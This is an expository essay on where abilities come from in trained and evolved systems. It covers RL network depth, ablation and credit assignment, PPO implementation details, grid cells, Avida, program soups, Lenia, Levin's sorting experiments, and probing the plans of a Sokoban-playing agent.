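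Wang and colleagues stress that performance often jumped at a "critical depth", such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. The score may exaggerate these jumps. An agent that falls at the start and one that falls just short of the goal both score zero, so steady progress could go unnoticed until the agent reached the goal. The scoring doesn't explain the change from falling to walking as easily.

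Adding layers also adds weights, but the extra weights aren't the main reason deeper networks did better. On the humanoid task, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 2,048 units, which had many times more weights.

Adding layers helped only under certain conditions. Two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, gained nothing from more than 4 layers. The contrastive method did much worse without a step that rescales the signals within the network. When agents learned from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the world, going from 4 layers to 64 made performance drastically worse in two of three worlds.

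A deep network could help an agent explore better and so collect more useful experience, or it could help the agent learn more from the same experience. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues let one agent, the collector, act in the world while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned only from its records. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. This held in all three worlds they tested, which suggests that the agent needed both the better experience and the deeper network.

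### Why the credits don't add up

When a skill needs two ingredients together, an ablation can seem to give each of them all the credit. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of games if it trains in a rich world with a good reward, and never succeeds if either is missing:

| Success rate (invented numbers) | Poor reward | Good reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare world | 0% | 0% |
| Rich world | 0% | 90% |

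Two researchers study an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. One replaces its rich world with a bare one, sees success fall by 90 percentage points, and credits the world with all 90. The other keeps the rich world but spoils the reward, sees the same fall, and credits the reward with all 90. Both experiments are sound, but the credits add up to 180 points, twice the agent's success rate.

Starting from the bare world and the poor reward doesn't help, because all of the gain then appears to come from whichever ingredient the researchers improve second.

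Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, would give each ingredient 45 points. The shares would add up to the right total, but they would depend on which ingredients the researchers listed. If the agent also needs a deep network, adding depth to the list reduces each share to 30, even though the agent and its training are the same.

Ablation results can also understate how much a factor contributes. If a rich world or a good reward would have been enough on its own to produce a behaviour, removing either one would leave the behaviour unchanged, and both would get zero credit. An ablation shows what a behaviour depends on, but not how to divide credit among the causes.

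### The code around an algorithm

Real results are messier than the invented ones, as two popular policy-gradient algorithms show. Both are designed to prevent any single update from changing the policy too much. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) limits how far the probabilities of the agent's actions may move. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a later and simpler refinement, uses a mechanism called clipping. If an action turned out better than expected, clipping gives no extra credit for raising its probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. For an action with a probability of 0.5, the credit stops growing at 0.6. Many people attributed PPO's better results to clipping.

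In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the published description of PPO barely mentioned or left out. For example, the code divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, sets the starting weights in a special way, and may reduce the learning rate during training. They trained agents with every combination of four such additions, using five seeds for each of the 16 combinations, and found that three of the four clearly mattered.

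They then tested both algorithms with and without the additions on three simulated bodies, training at least 80 agents for each average:

| Body | TRPO, plain | PPO, plain | TRPO with additions | PPO with additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Walker | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

The usual comparison was between plain TRPO and PPO with its code additions. On the hopper, PPO with the additions scores 470 points higher. If we change the algorithm first, it accounts for 99 of those points and the additions account for 371. If we start with the additions, they account for 423 and the algorithm accounts for 47. In either order, most of the improvement comes from the code additions.

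On the humanoid, switching from TRPO to PPO raises the score by 88 points when neither has the additions, but lowers it by 224 when both do. The 224-point gap is hard to reconcile with Engstrom and colleagues' claim that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the additions are the same. However, the comparison is not quite fair to PPO, because the researchers searched for the best set of additions for TRPO but used the standard set for PPO.

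They also trained PPO without clipping. It did about as well as the full algorithm on the humanoid, scoring 831 points against 806, but worse on the walker, scoring 2,867 against 3,292. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two versions as indistinguishable, which is too strong for the walker. The version without clipping also had the benefit of a search for the best additions.

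Clipping doesn't keep the policy within the limit it sets. It takes effect only after a probability has crossed the limit, so one large update can move the probability well past it. Engstrom and colleagues regularly observed this during training, and found that how much the policy changed depended partly on the additions.

Later work has found many more details of this kind. According to the economics survey, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) compared design choices across 250,000 trained agents, and Huang and colleagues (2022) listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari video games. The most consequential detail, according to the survey, is how the code handles time limits. When a game stops because time has run out, careless code may treat the agent as if it had died and could earn nothing more, so the agent learns from false estimates of future reward.

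*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm." Code and reward are also hard to separate, because code that rescales rewards changes the numbers the agent learns from even though the designers' formula stays the same. Heess and colleagues used a version of PPO with several additions to the code, including reward rescaling, and these may also have contributed to their agents' skill at jumping hurdles. An account of where a skill came from could just as easily leave out batch size, which made a large difference in hide-and-seek.

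### The dispute over grid cells

Researchers sometimes disagree about the source of a pattern inside a network even when they can run one another's code. The best-known case concerns grid cells, neurons that help represent where an animal is. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Place cells, in a neighbouring part of the brain, each fire at one or several seemingly random places. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help animals track their position from their own movements, a skill called path integration.

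Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) reported similar patterns in artificial networks in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. They trained a network to work out its location in a virtual space, mainly from signals about its movement (DeepMind, 2018). Some of its units became active in grid-like patterns, although nobody had specified a grid.

The researchers then connected this network to an agent that had to find goals in mazes. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells* reports that agents with grid units did far better than agents without them. When a previously closed door was open, the agents with grid units took the shortcut. Banino took this as a sign that the grid units let the agent work out a direct route to the goal. On this account, the patterns came from learning to navigate and also helped the agent do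 it.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argue that grid-like patterns in trained networks come mainly from choices that researchers make with grids in mind. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration in a simulated square 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grids, even though a single grid-like unit was enough to count and the researchers had concentrated on settings that had produced grids before.

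The format of the networks' position output mattered most. A network could output either two coordinates or the activity of a set of artificial place cells. Coordinates didn't produce grids, and neither did place cells whose activity only faded with distance from a preferred location. Grids appeared when each place cell's activity also dipped below its normal level in a ring around that location, but only if the dip had a particular shape.

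Schaeffer and colleagues also found that several papers described one formula for this dip but used another in their code, and that the published formula did not produce grids. The spacing of the grids depended on the width the researchers chose for the artificial place cells. An animal's brain has several groups of grid cells with different spacings, but almost all the networks developed only one group.

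Sorscher and colleagues replied to this criticism with the main defence of the link between navigation and grids. They had argued that the hexagonal patterns in Banino's result were indistinguishable from smoothed random noise, so they were not defending that result. They argue that grids appear when the artificial place cells have a suitable dip and the network's units can't have negative activity, and they support this with a mathematical theory of which place cells should lead to grids.

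Schaeffer and colleagues, who are critics of this work, confirmed part of the theory when they found that grids did not appear with place cells it rules out. Many of the failures among the 11,000 networks therefore don't count against the theory. But it also predicts that grids should be common with the place cells it allows, and that prediction did badly. In one dense search of that range, only one of 1,086 runs gave better grids than the formula in the published code, and two more runs with the same settings but different seeds did not.

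Both sides' results depend on the artificial place cells, so they argue largely about whether these cells are a reasonable model of the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that real place cells respond over areas of different sizes and have no surrounding dip in activity. If they are right, the researchers built much of the grid pattern into the task. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) later suggested, in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

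*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of grid-cell theories, reports that a requirement to represent positions efficiently can produce hexagonal grids by itself, but with axes that point in different directions. Networks that also learn path integration can develop a group of grids with aligned axes, as in the brain. The review cites support for this from several research groups, though some of their networks also had extra mathematical constraints.

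It is also uncertain whether networks use their grids to keep track of position. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, removed different kinds of unit from a trained network. Path integration depended on mostly band-like units, not on the most grid-like ones. Their network was different from Banino's, so the result doesn't rule out that grids helped Banino's agent take shortcuts. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* presents a network that learned path integration without developing any grid cells.

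## Artificial life with a complete record of its history

The dispute over grid cells is hard to settle partly because training changes all of a network's weights a little at a time, and the history of those changes is almost impossible to interpret even if researchers save it. Evolving programs can leave a clearer history. When a short program copies itself, each inherited change is usually a copying error in one or two instructions. Researchers can store every ancestor, rerun it and see what each error did.

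### Programs that earn running time

Avida is a software platform for experiments of this kind. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (The Panda's Thumb, 2014) mentions that Avida can save the full history of its lineages. It also objects to calling Avida a simulator, since the programs in it really do replicate, mutate and evolve. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how evolution can produce something too complicated to appear in one step.

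Each organism in their experiments is a circular list of instructions, drawn from 26 possible kinds, with a small virtual computer to run it. Every population began with 3,600 copies of one program that the researchers had written by hand. Fifteen of its 50 instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors change one instruction in 400 into another, add an instruction to one copy in 20, and remove an instruction from one copy in 20. A new copy takes its parent's place or a neighbouring one, killing any organism already there.

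An organism with more running time makes more copies of itself. Each organism gets running time in proportion to its length, and this time is multiplied if it reads 32-bit strings and writes out the result of one of nine logic functions. The hardest of these is EQU ("equals"), which writes a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms have only one logic instruction, nand, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five nands, plus instructions that move the strings around. The shortest program the researchers could write for it has 19 instructions.

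The two simplest functions each double an organism's running time, and EQU multiplies it by 32. The factors multiply together, so an organism that performs all nine functions gets $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as much running time as one of the same length that performs none. The rewards for the simpler functions resemble reward shaping. Each function is rewarded only once in an organism's life, so organisms can't build up reward through repetition like the corridor agent's pacing.

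### With and without the easier rewards

The researchers repeated the experiment under different rewards, keeping everything else the same:

| Rewarded functions | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- |
| all nine | 23 of 50 |
| all except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded. They tried more because their genomes tended to stay short and copy quickly. But there are about $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible genomes of 50 instructions, so both numbers are tiny by comparison. Without the simpler rewards, an organism halfway to EQU had no advantage over its neighbours, so selection faced the same limit as the policy-gradient rule.

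No single simpler function was essential. The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight, with ten populations for each, and EQU evolved at least once in every version. (Zero successes in 50 would also be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, so EQU may not be strictly impossible without the easier rewards.)

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions that EQU could build on. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, since in that theory complex features arise through changes to simpler ones that were already useful. The experiment seems a fair test of Darwin's hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about how often a world contains a suitable series of steps, because the researchers supplied the steps and gave larger rewards for harder functions.

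### A harmful mutation that turned out to matter

For one successful population, the researchers traced the line of descent from the first program to the most common organism at the end. Offspring differed from their parent at 344 steps along this line, and EQU appeared at the 111th. Of those first 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 did not affect it and 18 reduced it. Beneficial steps are common partly because this was the lineage that prevailed, and a random sample of mutations would contain a much smaller share of them.

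Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3% and could have spread by luck or alongside a useful mutation. But at step 110, a single changed instruction destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest rewarded functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genome. The next mutation in the line produced EQU but broke AND. By the published reward factors, gaining EQU multiplied running time by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4, so the new organism had eight times its parent's running time and four times its grandparent's.

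The stored history shows that the harmful mutation came just before EQU, but not whether EQU depended on it. The researchers therefore reversed the mutation from step 110 in the first organism that could perform EQU, and the organism lost that ability. The mutation was necessary for EQU in that genome, although it had looked only harmful when it appeared. The mutation immediately before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 successful populations, and reversing it eliminated EQU in three of those five.

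The last mutation before EQU first worked completed a mechanism that selection had mostly assembled for other purposes, though a person who saw only that step might credit it with the whole skill. Lenski and colleagues checked this by replacing each of the 60 instructions in the first EQU organism, one at a time, with an instruction that did nothing. Thirty-five of the replacements destroyed EQU. Of these 35 instructions, 22 also served simpler functions, and all but one of those that had evolved were in place before EQU first worked.

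Replacing instructions one by one can also underestimate how many a function needs. One evolved organism seemed to perform EQU with only 17 instructions, two fewer than the shortest program written by hand. But it had backup instructions, so replacing one did no damage as long as another could do its job. Ablations have this problem whenever either of two causes would be enough, and this program was short enough for someone to notice it.

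The routes to EQU varied widely. It first appeared after 51 to 721 steps, and the organisms that produced it could already perform between four and eight of the simpler functions. Twenty-seven populations with the same rewards never evolved it in the time allowed. The complete history of one lineage therefore explains how that lineage acquired EQU, but repeated runs are needed to show how much the result depended on the rewards and how much on luck.

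### A copy of the world without selection

Evidence for selection is often less direct than in Avida. A mutation carried by every member of a population may have spread because it was useful, but some mutations would also become universal if survival were completely random. Some family lines die out in each generation, until everyone alive descends from a single ancestor and carries its mutations. In a population of 3,600 equally fit organisms, each has a 1 in 3,600 chance of becoming that ancestor.

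Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, pioneers of measuring evolution in artificial life, tested whether luck could explain a gene's success by comparing a world with a "neutral" copy of itself. Births, deaths and mutations were as frequent in the copy as in the original, but chance alone decided which organisms bred and which died. They measured how long genes persisted and how widely they spread in both worlds. If a gene did much better than any gene in the neutral copy, luck was a poor explanation.

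This comparison ablates selection but leaves the mutations, the population size and the starting program unchanged. It can show that selection favoured something, but not what the gene was useful for. Finding that out still takes an experiment like the reversal of step 110.

A related test concerns whole trends, such as the growth of more complex brains. Average complexity can rise even when complex organisms have no advantage. If organisms start out about as simple as they can be, random changes can make them more complex but almost never simpler. Biologists call such a trend passive, and call it driven if selection favours greater complexity.

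Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2008), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, looked for this difference in Polyworld, a simulated world in which agents controlled by small neural networks live, breed and die. They had already found that the networks' activity became more complex over many generations, according to a measure from information theory. The networks' connections had become more elaborate and adjusted faster during an agent's life.

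To test whether selection was responsible, the researchers let a population evolve normally and recorded the time of each birth and death. In the matching passive run, births and deaths happened at the same times, but the program chose at random which agents reproduced and which died, so being good at finding food gave an agent no advantage.

Complexity at first rose faster in the driven runs than in the passive ones, so selection favoured it at that stage. It later levelled off in the driven runs but kept rising in the passive runs through random drift. Once the agents coped well enough with their world, selection seems to have held complexity steady. Yaeger and colleagues conclude that, within a single species and niche, the evolution of complexity is always driven, but "not always driven in the same direction." Someone who compared only the final networks could easily have mistaken the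 passive population for the product of selection.

### Worlds without a stated fitness

In Avida, the researchers chose nine functions to reward. Tierra, an earlier world built by the biologist Thomas Ray, did not reward any particular task. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Ray wrote one self-copying program by hand and released it into a virtual computer, where its descendants mutated and competed for processor time and memory. Some became parasites, which used other programs' instructions to copy themselves, and some came to depend on one another.

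A parasite can be shorter than its host because it doesn't need its own instructions for copying. This means it takes less time to copy, but it can reproduce only where there are hosts to exploit. Parasitism depended heavily on the other inhabitants of the world, much as climbing ramps in hide-and-seek depended on hiders who built forts. Ray didn't have to specify parasitism as a goal, but he did have to supply the first program that could copy itself, because without it there would have been nothing to select.

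In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) filled several simulated worlds with random programs, none of which could copy itself, and used no explicit measure of fitness. Self-copying programs still tended to appear, whether or not the researchers added random mutations.

One of these worlds, BFF, is a "soup" of strings of 64 bytes. The computer picks two strings at random, joins them end to end and runs the result as one program. Then it cuts them apart and puts them back. Some bytes are instructions, but most do nothing. An instruction may copy a byte from one place in the joined string to another, so a string can alter itself or its partner while the program runs. If one string happens to contain a loop that copies its own 64 bytes over its partner, two copies go back into the soup instead of one, and from then on the strings differ in fitness.

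Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that letting programs interact was an effective way to find such copiers. They detected copying by compressing the soup, since thousands of similar strings shrink to a much smaller file, but this worked only after one type had taken over. Two of them later helped develop a direct test. It runs a program against random partners five times in a row, using the latest copy each time, and repeats this in several separate chains. If enough bytes survive in the same places, the program counts as a self-copier.

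With this test, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, could count how many programs appear before the first self-copier, even if it dies out at once. They compared the soup with a process that simply makes up new strings at random:

| Where the programs come from | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
| --- | --- |
| the interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
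| random strings, with bytes as common as in a soup near takeover | 1,700,000 |
| random strings, half of whose bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| the same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Plain chance was about six times slower than the soup, but chance with a suitable mix of bytes was much faster. In the last row, the byte 64 makes it easier for a program to start reading at the beginning of one string and writing at the beginning of the other. The soup tested about 53 times as many programs as this method. (The paper's own factor of 25 fits a count of interactions, each of which produces two new programs.)

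The mix in the third row comes from the soup itself, but the next mix works better and requires only a coin toss between instructions and other bytes. This weakens the case that the soup's interactions were valuable because they discovered the third-row mix. However, people who knew the language chose the coin-toss recipe, and nobody gave the soup such help. Chance also compares less well with the soup when strings change gradually. If each byte has a 1 in 200 chance of changing, and all bytes are equally likely, finding a copier takes about 950 million programs. With the best mix, the same gradual changes take only 1.9 million, still fewer than the soup needs.

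Interactions matter more for the spread of copiers, since a copier that never meets another string can't spread, however it arose. Knierim and colleagues also blocked interactions that joined previously copied pieces into longer ones beyond a certain limit. Copiers still emerged, though somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits that allowed copying, but they didn't take over. Interaction therefore explains their spread much better than their first appearance. Earlier work had suggested that such limits stopped self-copiers from emerging, but an observer who could detect only the takeover was bound to confuse emergence with spread.

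Even here, people supplied a large part of what a self-copier needs, because the main version of BFF has a copying instruction that automatically moves to the next byte to be read. When the researchers prevented all direct copying, programs could build a copier only by raising and lowering the values of bytes. Some still did, but it took much longer, and only 40% of runs had produced a copier after 50 million rounds.

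### Searching for a world instead of an organism

Lenia is a continuous relative of Conway's Game of Life. Both are cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its value based on the values around it. A cell in the Game of Life is either on or off, while a cell in Lenia can also take any value in between. Lenia has no programs or fixed bodies, but its cell values can form a pattern that looks like a soft blob gliding across the screen.

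Most possible rules for Lenia produce nothing of interest, so finding a good one takes a search. Hamon and colleagues (2024) automated this search in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*. They looked for rules that produce varied, stable patterns that can move around and respond to obstacles without falling apart. They used disturbances both to choose between rules and to test the results.

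Roughly, their program chose a target location, put obstacles in the grid, and adjusted the rule and the starting pattern so that the blob ended up closer to the target. It then repeated this with other targets, starting from the most promising rules so far. A blob that dissolved on contact with an obstacle would not reach the target, so the search favoured blobs that held together and kept moving.

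Nothing inside Lenia receives a reward, and the finished patterns don't learn. But the search that found them rewarded reaching a target despite obstacles, which is close to the ability that makes them look like agents. In the program soup, nobody selected strings for copying themselves, and the researchers only checked whether any did. Both worlds run on fixed rules without a stated fitness, but only the soup is good evidence that such rules can produce an ability without anyone searching for it.

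The patterns in Lenia are still remarkable, because a blob has no separate sensors, brain or muscles, and one uniform rule produces all of its behaviour. The search can explain why Hamon and colleagues ended up with this rule, but explaining why the rule makes a blob steer round an obstacle requires following how the cells affect one another.

### Sorting numbers, and Levin's larger claim

The biologist Michael Levin thinks that some abilities have a source other than design or selection. Part of his evidence is an experiment on sorting. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, took three textbook methods for sorting a list of numbers and rewrote them so that each number acts on its own. In the rewritten bubble sort, for example, a number is compared with its neighbours and swaps places with one if the two are in the wrong order. Some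 numbers were "frozen" and failed to move when they should have.

They report two unexpected abilities. The first is "delayed gratification", a temporary step away from the goal that leads to a gain later. They measured progress by the share of numbers that were larger than the one to their left, which sometimes fell before rising again. They scored the eventual gain relative to the loss, and this score rose as they froze more numbers. For bubble sort, it rose from 0.24 with none frozen to 0.37 with three.

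A four-number list shows how this can happen. In 3, 4, 1, 2, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. Bubble sort may swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 3, 1, 4, 2, where only one is. By the researchers' measure, the list has got worse. But the count of all pairs in the wrong order, adjacent or not, has fallen from four to three. Every swap in bubble sort lowers this count by exactly one, with or without frozen numbers, so by this measure the list never gets further from being sorted. The apparent patience depends on how the observer measures progress. Frozen numbers change which swaps happen first, and that could change the researchers' score without anything in the list responding to an obstacle.

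The second ability is clustering. The researchers mixed numbers that followed different sorting methods, and numbers with the same method tended to gather for a while, even though no number had information about another's method. In a mixture of bubble sort and selection sort, an average of 72% of numbers were next to a number with the same method at the peak, up from 50% at the start. When both groups followed the same method, the peak was 65%. The difference between the two peaks is modest but, over 100 repetitions, unlikely to be chance.

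Zhang and colleagues also tested whether differences in efficiency could explain the clusters. Numbers sorted by a more efficient method should reach their places sooner and so end up together until the slower ones reach theirs. When the researchers allowed repeated values, so that clusters could survive in a sorted list, the clusters lasted in the two mixtures that combined a fast method with a slow one, but not in the mixture of two equally slow ones. The researchers accept that efficiency can explain the result.

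Levin draws a much larger conclusion, most fully in the preprint *Ingressing Minds*. In the talk *Patterns of form and behavior beyond emergence*, he asks where the forms that growing bodies aim for come from, if not only from genes and environment, and answers that they come from a structured space of patterns. He calls it Platonic, without meaning to follow Plato closely. His short talk *Platonic Space* gives the argument in steps, which *Michael Levin's Platonic Space Argument* (2025), a blog post by an economist, sets out roughly as follows:

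1. Mathematics contains specific facts, such as the value of $e$, that follow from very few assumptions. We get more out than we put in.
2. Some of these facts help to explain physics and biology, which would be different if the facts were.
3. Nothing in the physical world, including any history of selection, could make the facts different.
4. So the facts influence the physical world but are not part of it, and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.
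5. Some of the patterns may be more like minds than like numbers, and algorithms and robots may be able to host them as well as living things.

The sorting experiment matters for the last step. In a 2025 text, also called *Platonic Space*, Levin points to behaviours "allowed by the algorithm but not directly prescribed by it", and describes both machines and living bodies as interfaces to these patterns. He thinks that if a few lines of code can do something that nobody designed or selected, we should look for such abilities everywhere.

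The narrower claim is right. Nobody programmed the numbers to cluster, and nothing in their history selected them for it, so an account of skill that mentions only rewards and selection would leave this out. Box surfing was similar in part, because the physics allowed it before any agent tried it. The disagreement is about whether the rules fully explain such behaviour or it needs a further source.

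Brett Hall argues on the podcast TokCast that it doesn't, according to a forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* Once each number moves on its own, he says, the researchers are studying a group of agents with local rules rather than the original algorithm, and such groups are well known to form patterns. Stephen Wolfram makes the general point, though not in reply to Levin, in a retrospective on *A New Kind of Science*. His favourite example, rule 30, is about as simple as a program can be, yet it produces a very complex pattern from a row of black and white cells.

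*Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026), an essay on another blog, traces the source to physical constraints. Snowflakes have six-fold symmetry because of the angle at which water molecules bond, so explaining it doesn't require a Platonic hexagon. This explanation works well for snowflakes but less well for sorting, which gives the same clusters on any computer. The constraint on sorting is logical, and Levin could say that a logical constraint is what he means by a fact outside physics.

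The economist's objection applies here. A formalist, who thinks mathematics consists of the consequences of rules that people adopt, can agree that nothing physical sets the value of $e$ and still deny that it exists in a separate realm. So Levin's argument works only for readers who already think mathematical facts exist independently of us. Many philosophers and mathematicians do, but the sorting experiment gives the others no reason to agree.

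The claim that the patterns cause anything also has a problem. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin relies on the idea that A causes B if changing A would have changed B. Lenski and colleagues could apply this test to step 110 by changing the instruction back and running the program. But by Levin's own third step, nobody can change $e$. He can ask us to imagine it was different, but it is unclear what a world with different mathematics would be like, and no experiment can settle the question.

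In the sorting experiment, factors that researchers can change already explain the result. Clustering is weaker when all the numbers follow the same method, and it lasts only when the methods differ in speed. A Platonist and a formalist would run the same tests and get the same answer. Levin's framework would add something if a map of his space predicted an untested system's abilities where the rules alone could not. The economist acknowledges that success in the laboratory would make his objection irrelevant.

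## What is found inside trained networks

Lenski and colleagues could find out which instructions an evolved program needed by replacing them one at a time. But a network that plays Sokoban can have more than a million weights, and a single weight rarely has a function that a person could name. The world-model theorems also don't cover an agent with a single goal, so researchers rely on probes and interventions.

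### A puzzle and a network with no planner

Thomas Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent on an 8-by-8 board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it and can't push two at once. Its reward is 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. Taking the nearest reward can be a mistake, because a box on a target at the mouth of a corridor may permanently cut the agent off from the other boxes.

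The network is a DRC, a type that researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each with a memory that holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates the numbers for a square using that square and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and keeps its memory for the next move. It has no built-in component for simulating or comparing moves. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not been trained on.

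It also solved more levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps before its first move. Extra time should help an agent that plans, but it might also help one that relies on a large collection of learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore wanted evidence of planning from inside the network. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The usual definition in reinforcement learning also requires an explicit model of the world, which this agent lacks.

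### Reading a plan from the network's memory

The researchers guessed that the network stores its plan as a map. For each square, they asked which direction the agent would next push a box off it, and which direction the agent would next step onto it from. Each question has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". The correct answers are known only after the agent has finished playing.

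They then trained linear probes to predict the answers from the network's memory. A linear probe can only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for the square being predicted. The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about nine times in ten. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers scored each of the five answers separately from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores, which would give such a probe only about 0.19.

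For a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the network's memory:

| What the probe predicts | Squares it reads | Score from the memory (lowest to highest layer score) | Score from the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| where a box will go | 1 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| where a box will go | 9 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |
| how the agent will arrive | 1 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| how the agent will arrive | 9 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |

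The baseline matters because a probe can learn regularities from the board without any help from the network. For example, a box beside an empty target often ends up on it. Giving the baseline nine squares instead of one doubles its scores. The scores from the memory alone would not show how much came from such regularities.

The comparison is limited, however, because a sufficiently powerful probe could predict the agent's moves from the board alone. The board at the start of a level already determines those moves, and anyone with a copy of the network could run it to find them. The high scores mean that the network has already done much of the computation needed to predict the moves, and that a very simple calculation can recover the result.

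Probing also gave evidence against the idea that the network stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up, right". Probes that read the whole memory of a layer to predict the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than their baseline, despite having 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes.

### Watching plans form

Reading every square at once produces a map of arrows across the board. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor with the agent on the wrong side. After a few more passes through the layers, they showed a longer route that worked. In other levels, arrows spread forward from a box and backward from a target until they met. Bush and colleagues say this resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that looks for a route from both ends at once.

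They also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. Over those passes, the arrows became steadily better at predicting what the agent would later do.

The pictures are persuasive, but the researchers designed many of the levels to make plans easy to see. The arrows show only that one route replaced another, not that the agent noticed the blocked corridor and changed its mind.

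Researchers had already run into a similar problem with heat maps, or saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to matter most to an agent's choice. If a map highlights the score display in an Atari game, someone might conclude that the agent is tracking its score. To test this, one could change the displayed score, leave the rest of the game alone, and see whether the agent acts differently. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how people used these maps and found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They then tested such explanations by changing the games, using three types of map, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting what to test than for explaining what an agent does.

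### Writing in a different plan

Information can be readable in a network without affecting what the agent does. The corridor agent observes the number of its square, so a probe could calculate its exact distance from the chest. But the agent steps right whatever the distance. It is similarly unclear whether grid-like patterns in networks that track their position affect what those networks do.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the Sokoban agent used its plan by writing a different one into its memory. A one-square probe has 32 weights for each answer. Adding the weights for "never" to the memory of a square makes the probe more likely to read "never" there:

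$$g' = g + w_{\text{never}}$$

Here $g$ is the list of 32 numbers in the square's memory, and $w_{\text{never}}$ is the list of weights. If the network uses this information as the probe does, the agent should now avoid the square.

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 25 in which it could push the last box by a short route or a long one. Rotating and reflecting them gave 200 levels of each kind. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" along that route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent solved the level the long way round. For comparison, they added random numbers of a similar overall size:

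| Route and numbers added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| agent's route, from the probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| agent's route, random | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| box's route, from the probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| box's route, random | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Random numbers redirected the agent surprisingly often, presumably because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert it. Their success also varied greatly from one random set to another. The 56% for boxes in the first layer is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, but the third-layer results are convincing.

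A further experiment is more impressive because the intervention improved the agent's play, and making an agent play worse is fairly easy. In 200 levels, a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lay at the far end. The agent always pushed the first box straight onto its target, which blocked the corridor, and so it failed. When given time to stand still first, it solved most of these levels. Writing a single step of the right plan into its memory, such as marking the mouth of the corridor as a square it would later walk through, could have the same effect.

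Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, objected that handcrafted levels like these are too easy. They trained their own DRC network, and their probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. They then intervened at thousands of moments in hard levels from a standard collection. Changing the plan for a box changed the agent's action as intended 49% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when they counted an intervention as successful if any of the three other directions worked, because the network often did not make pushes that would have left the level unsolvable. Changing the plan for the agent's own route succeeded only 7% of the time by the first measure and 21% by the second.

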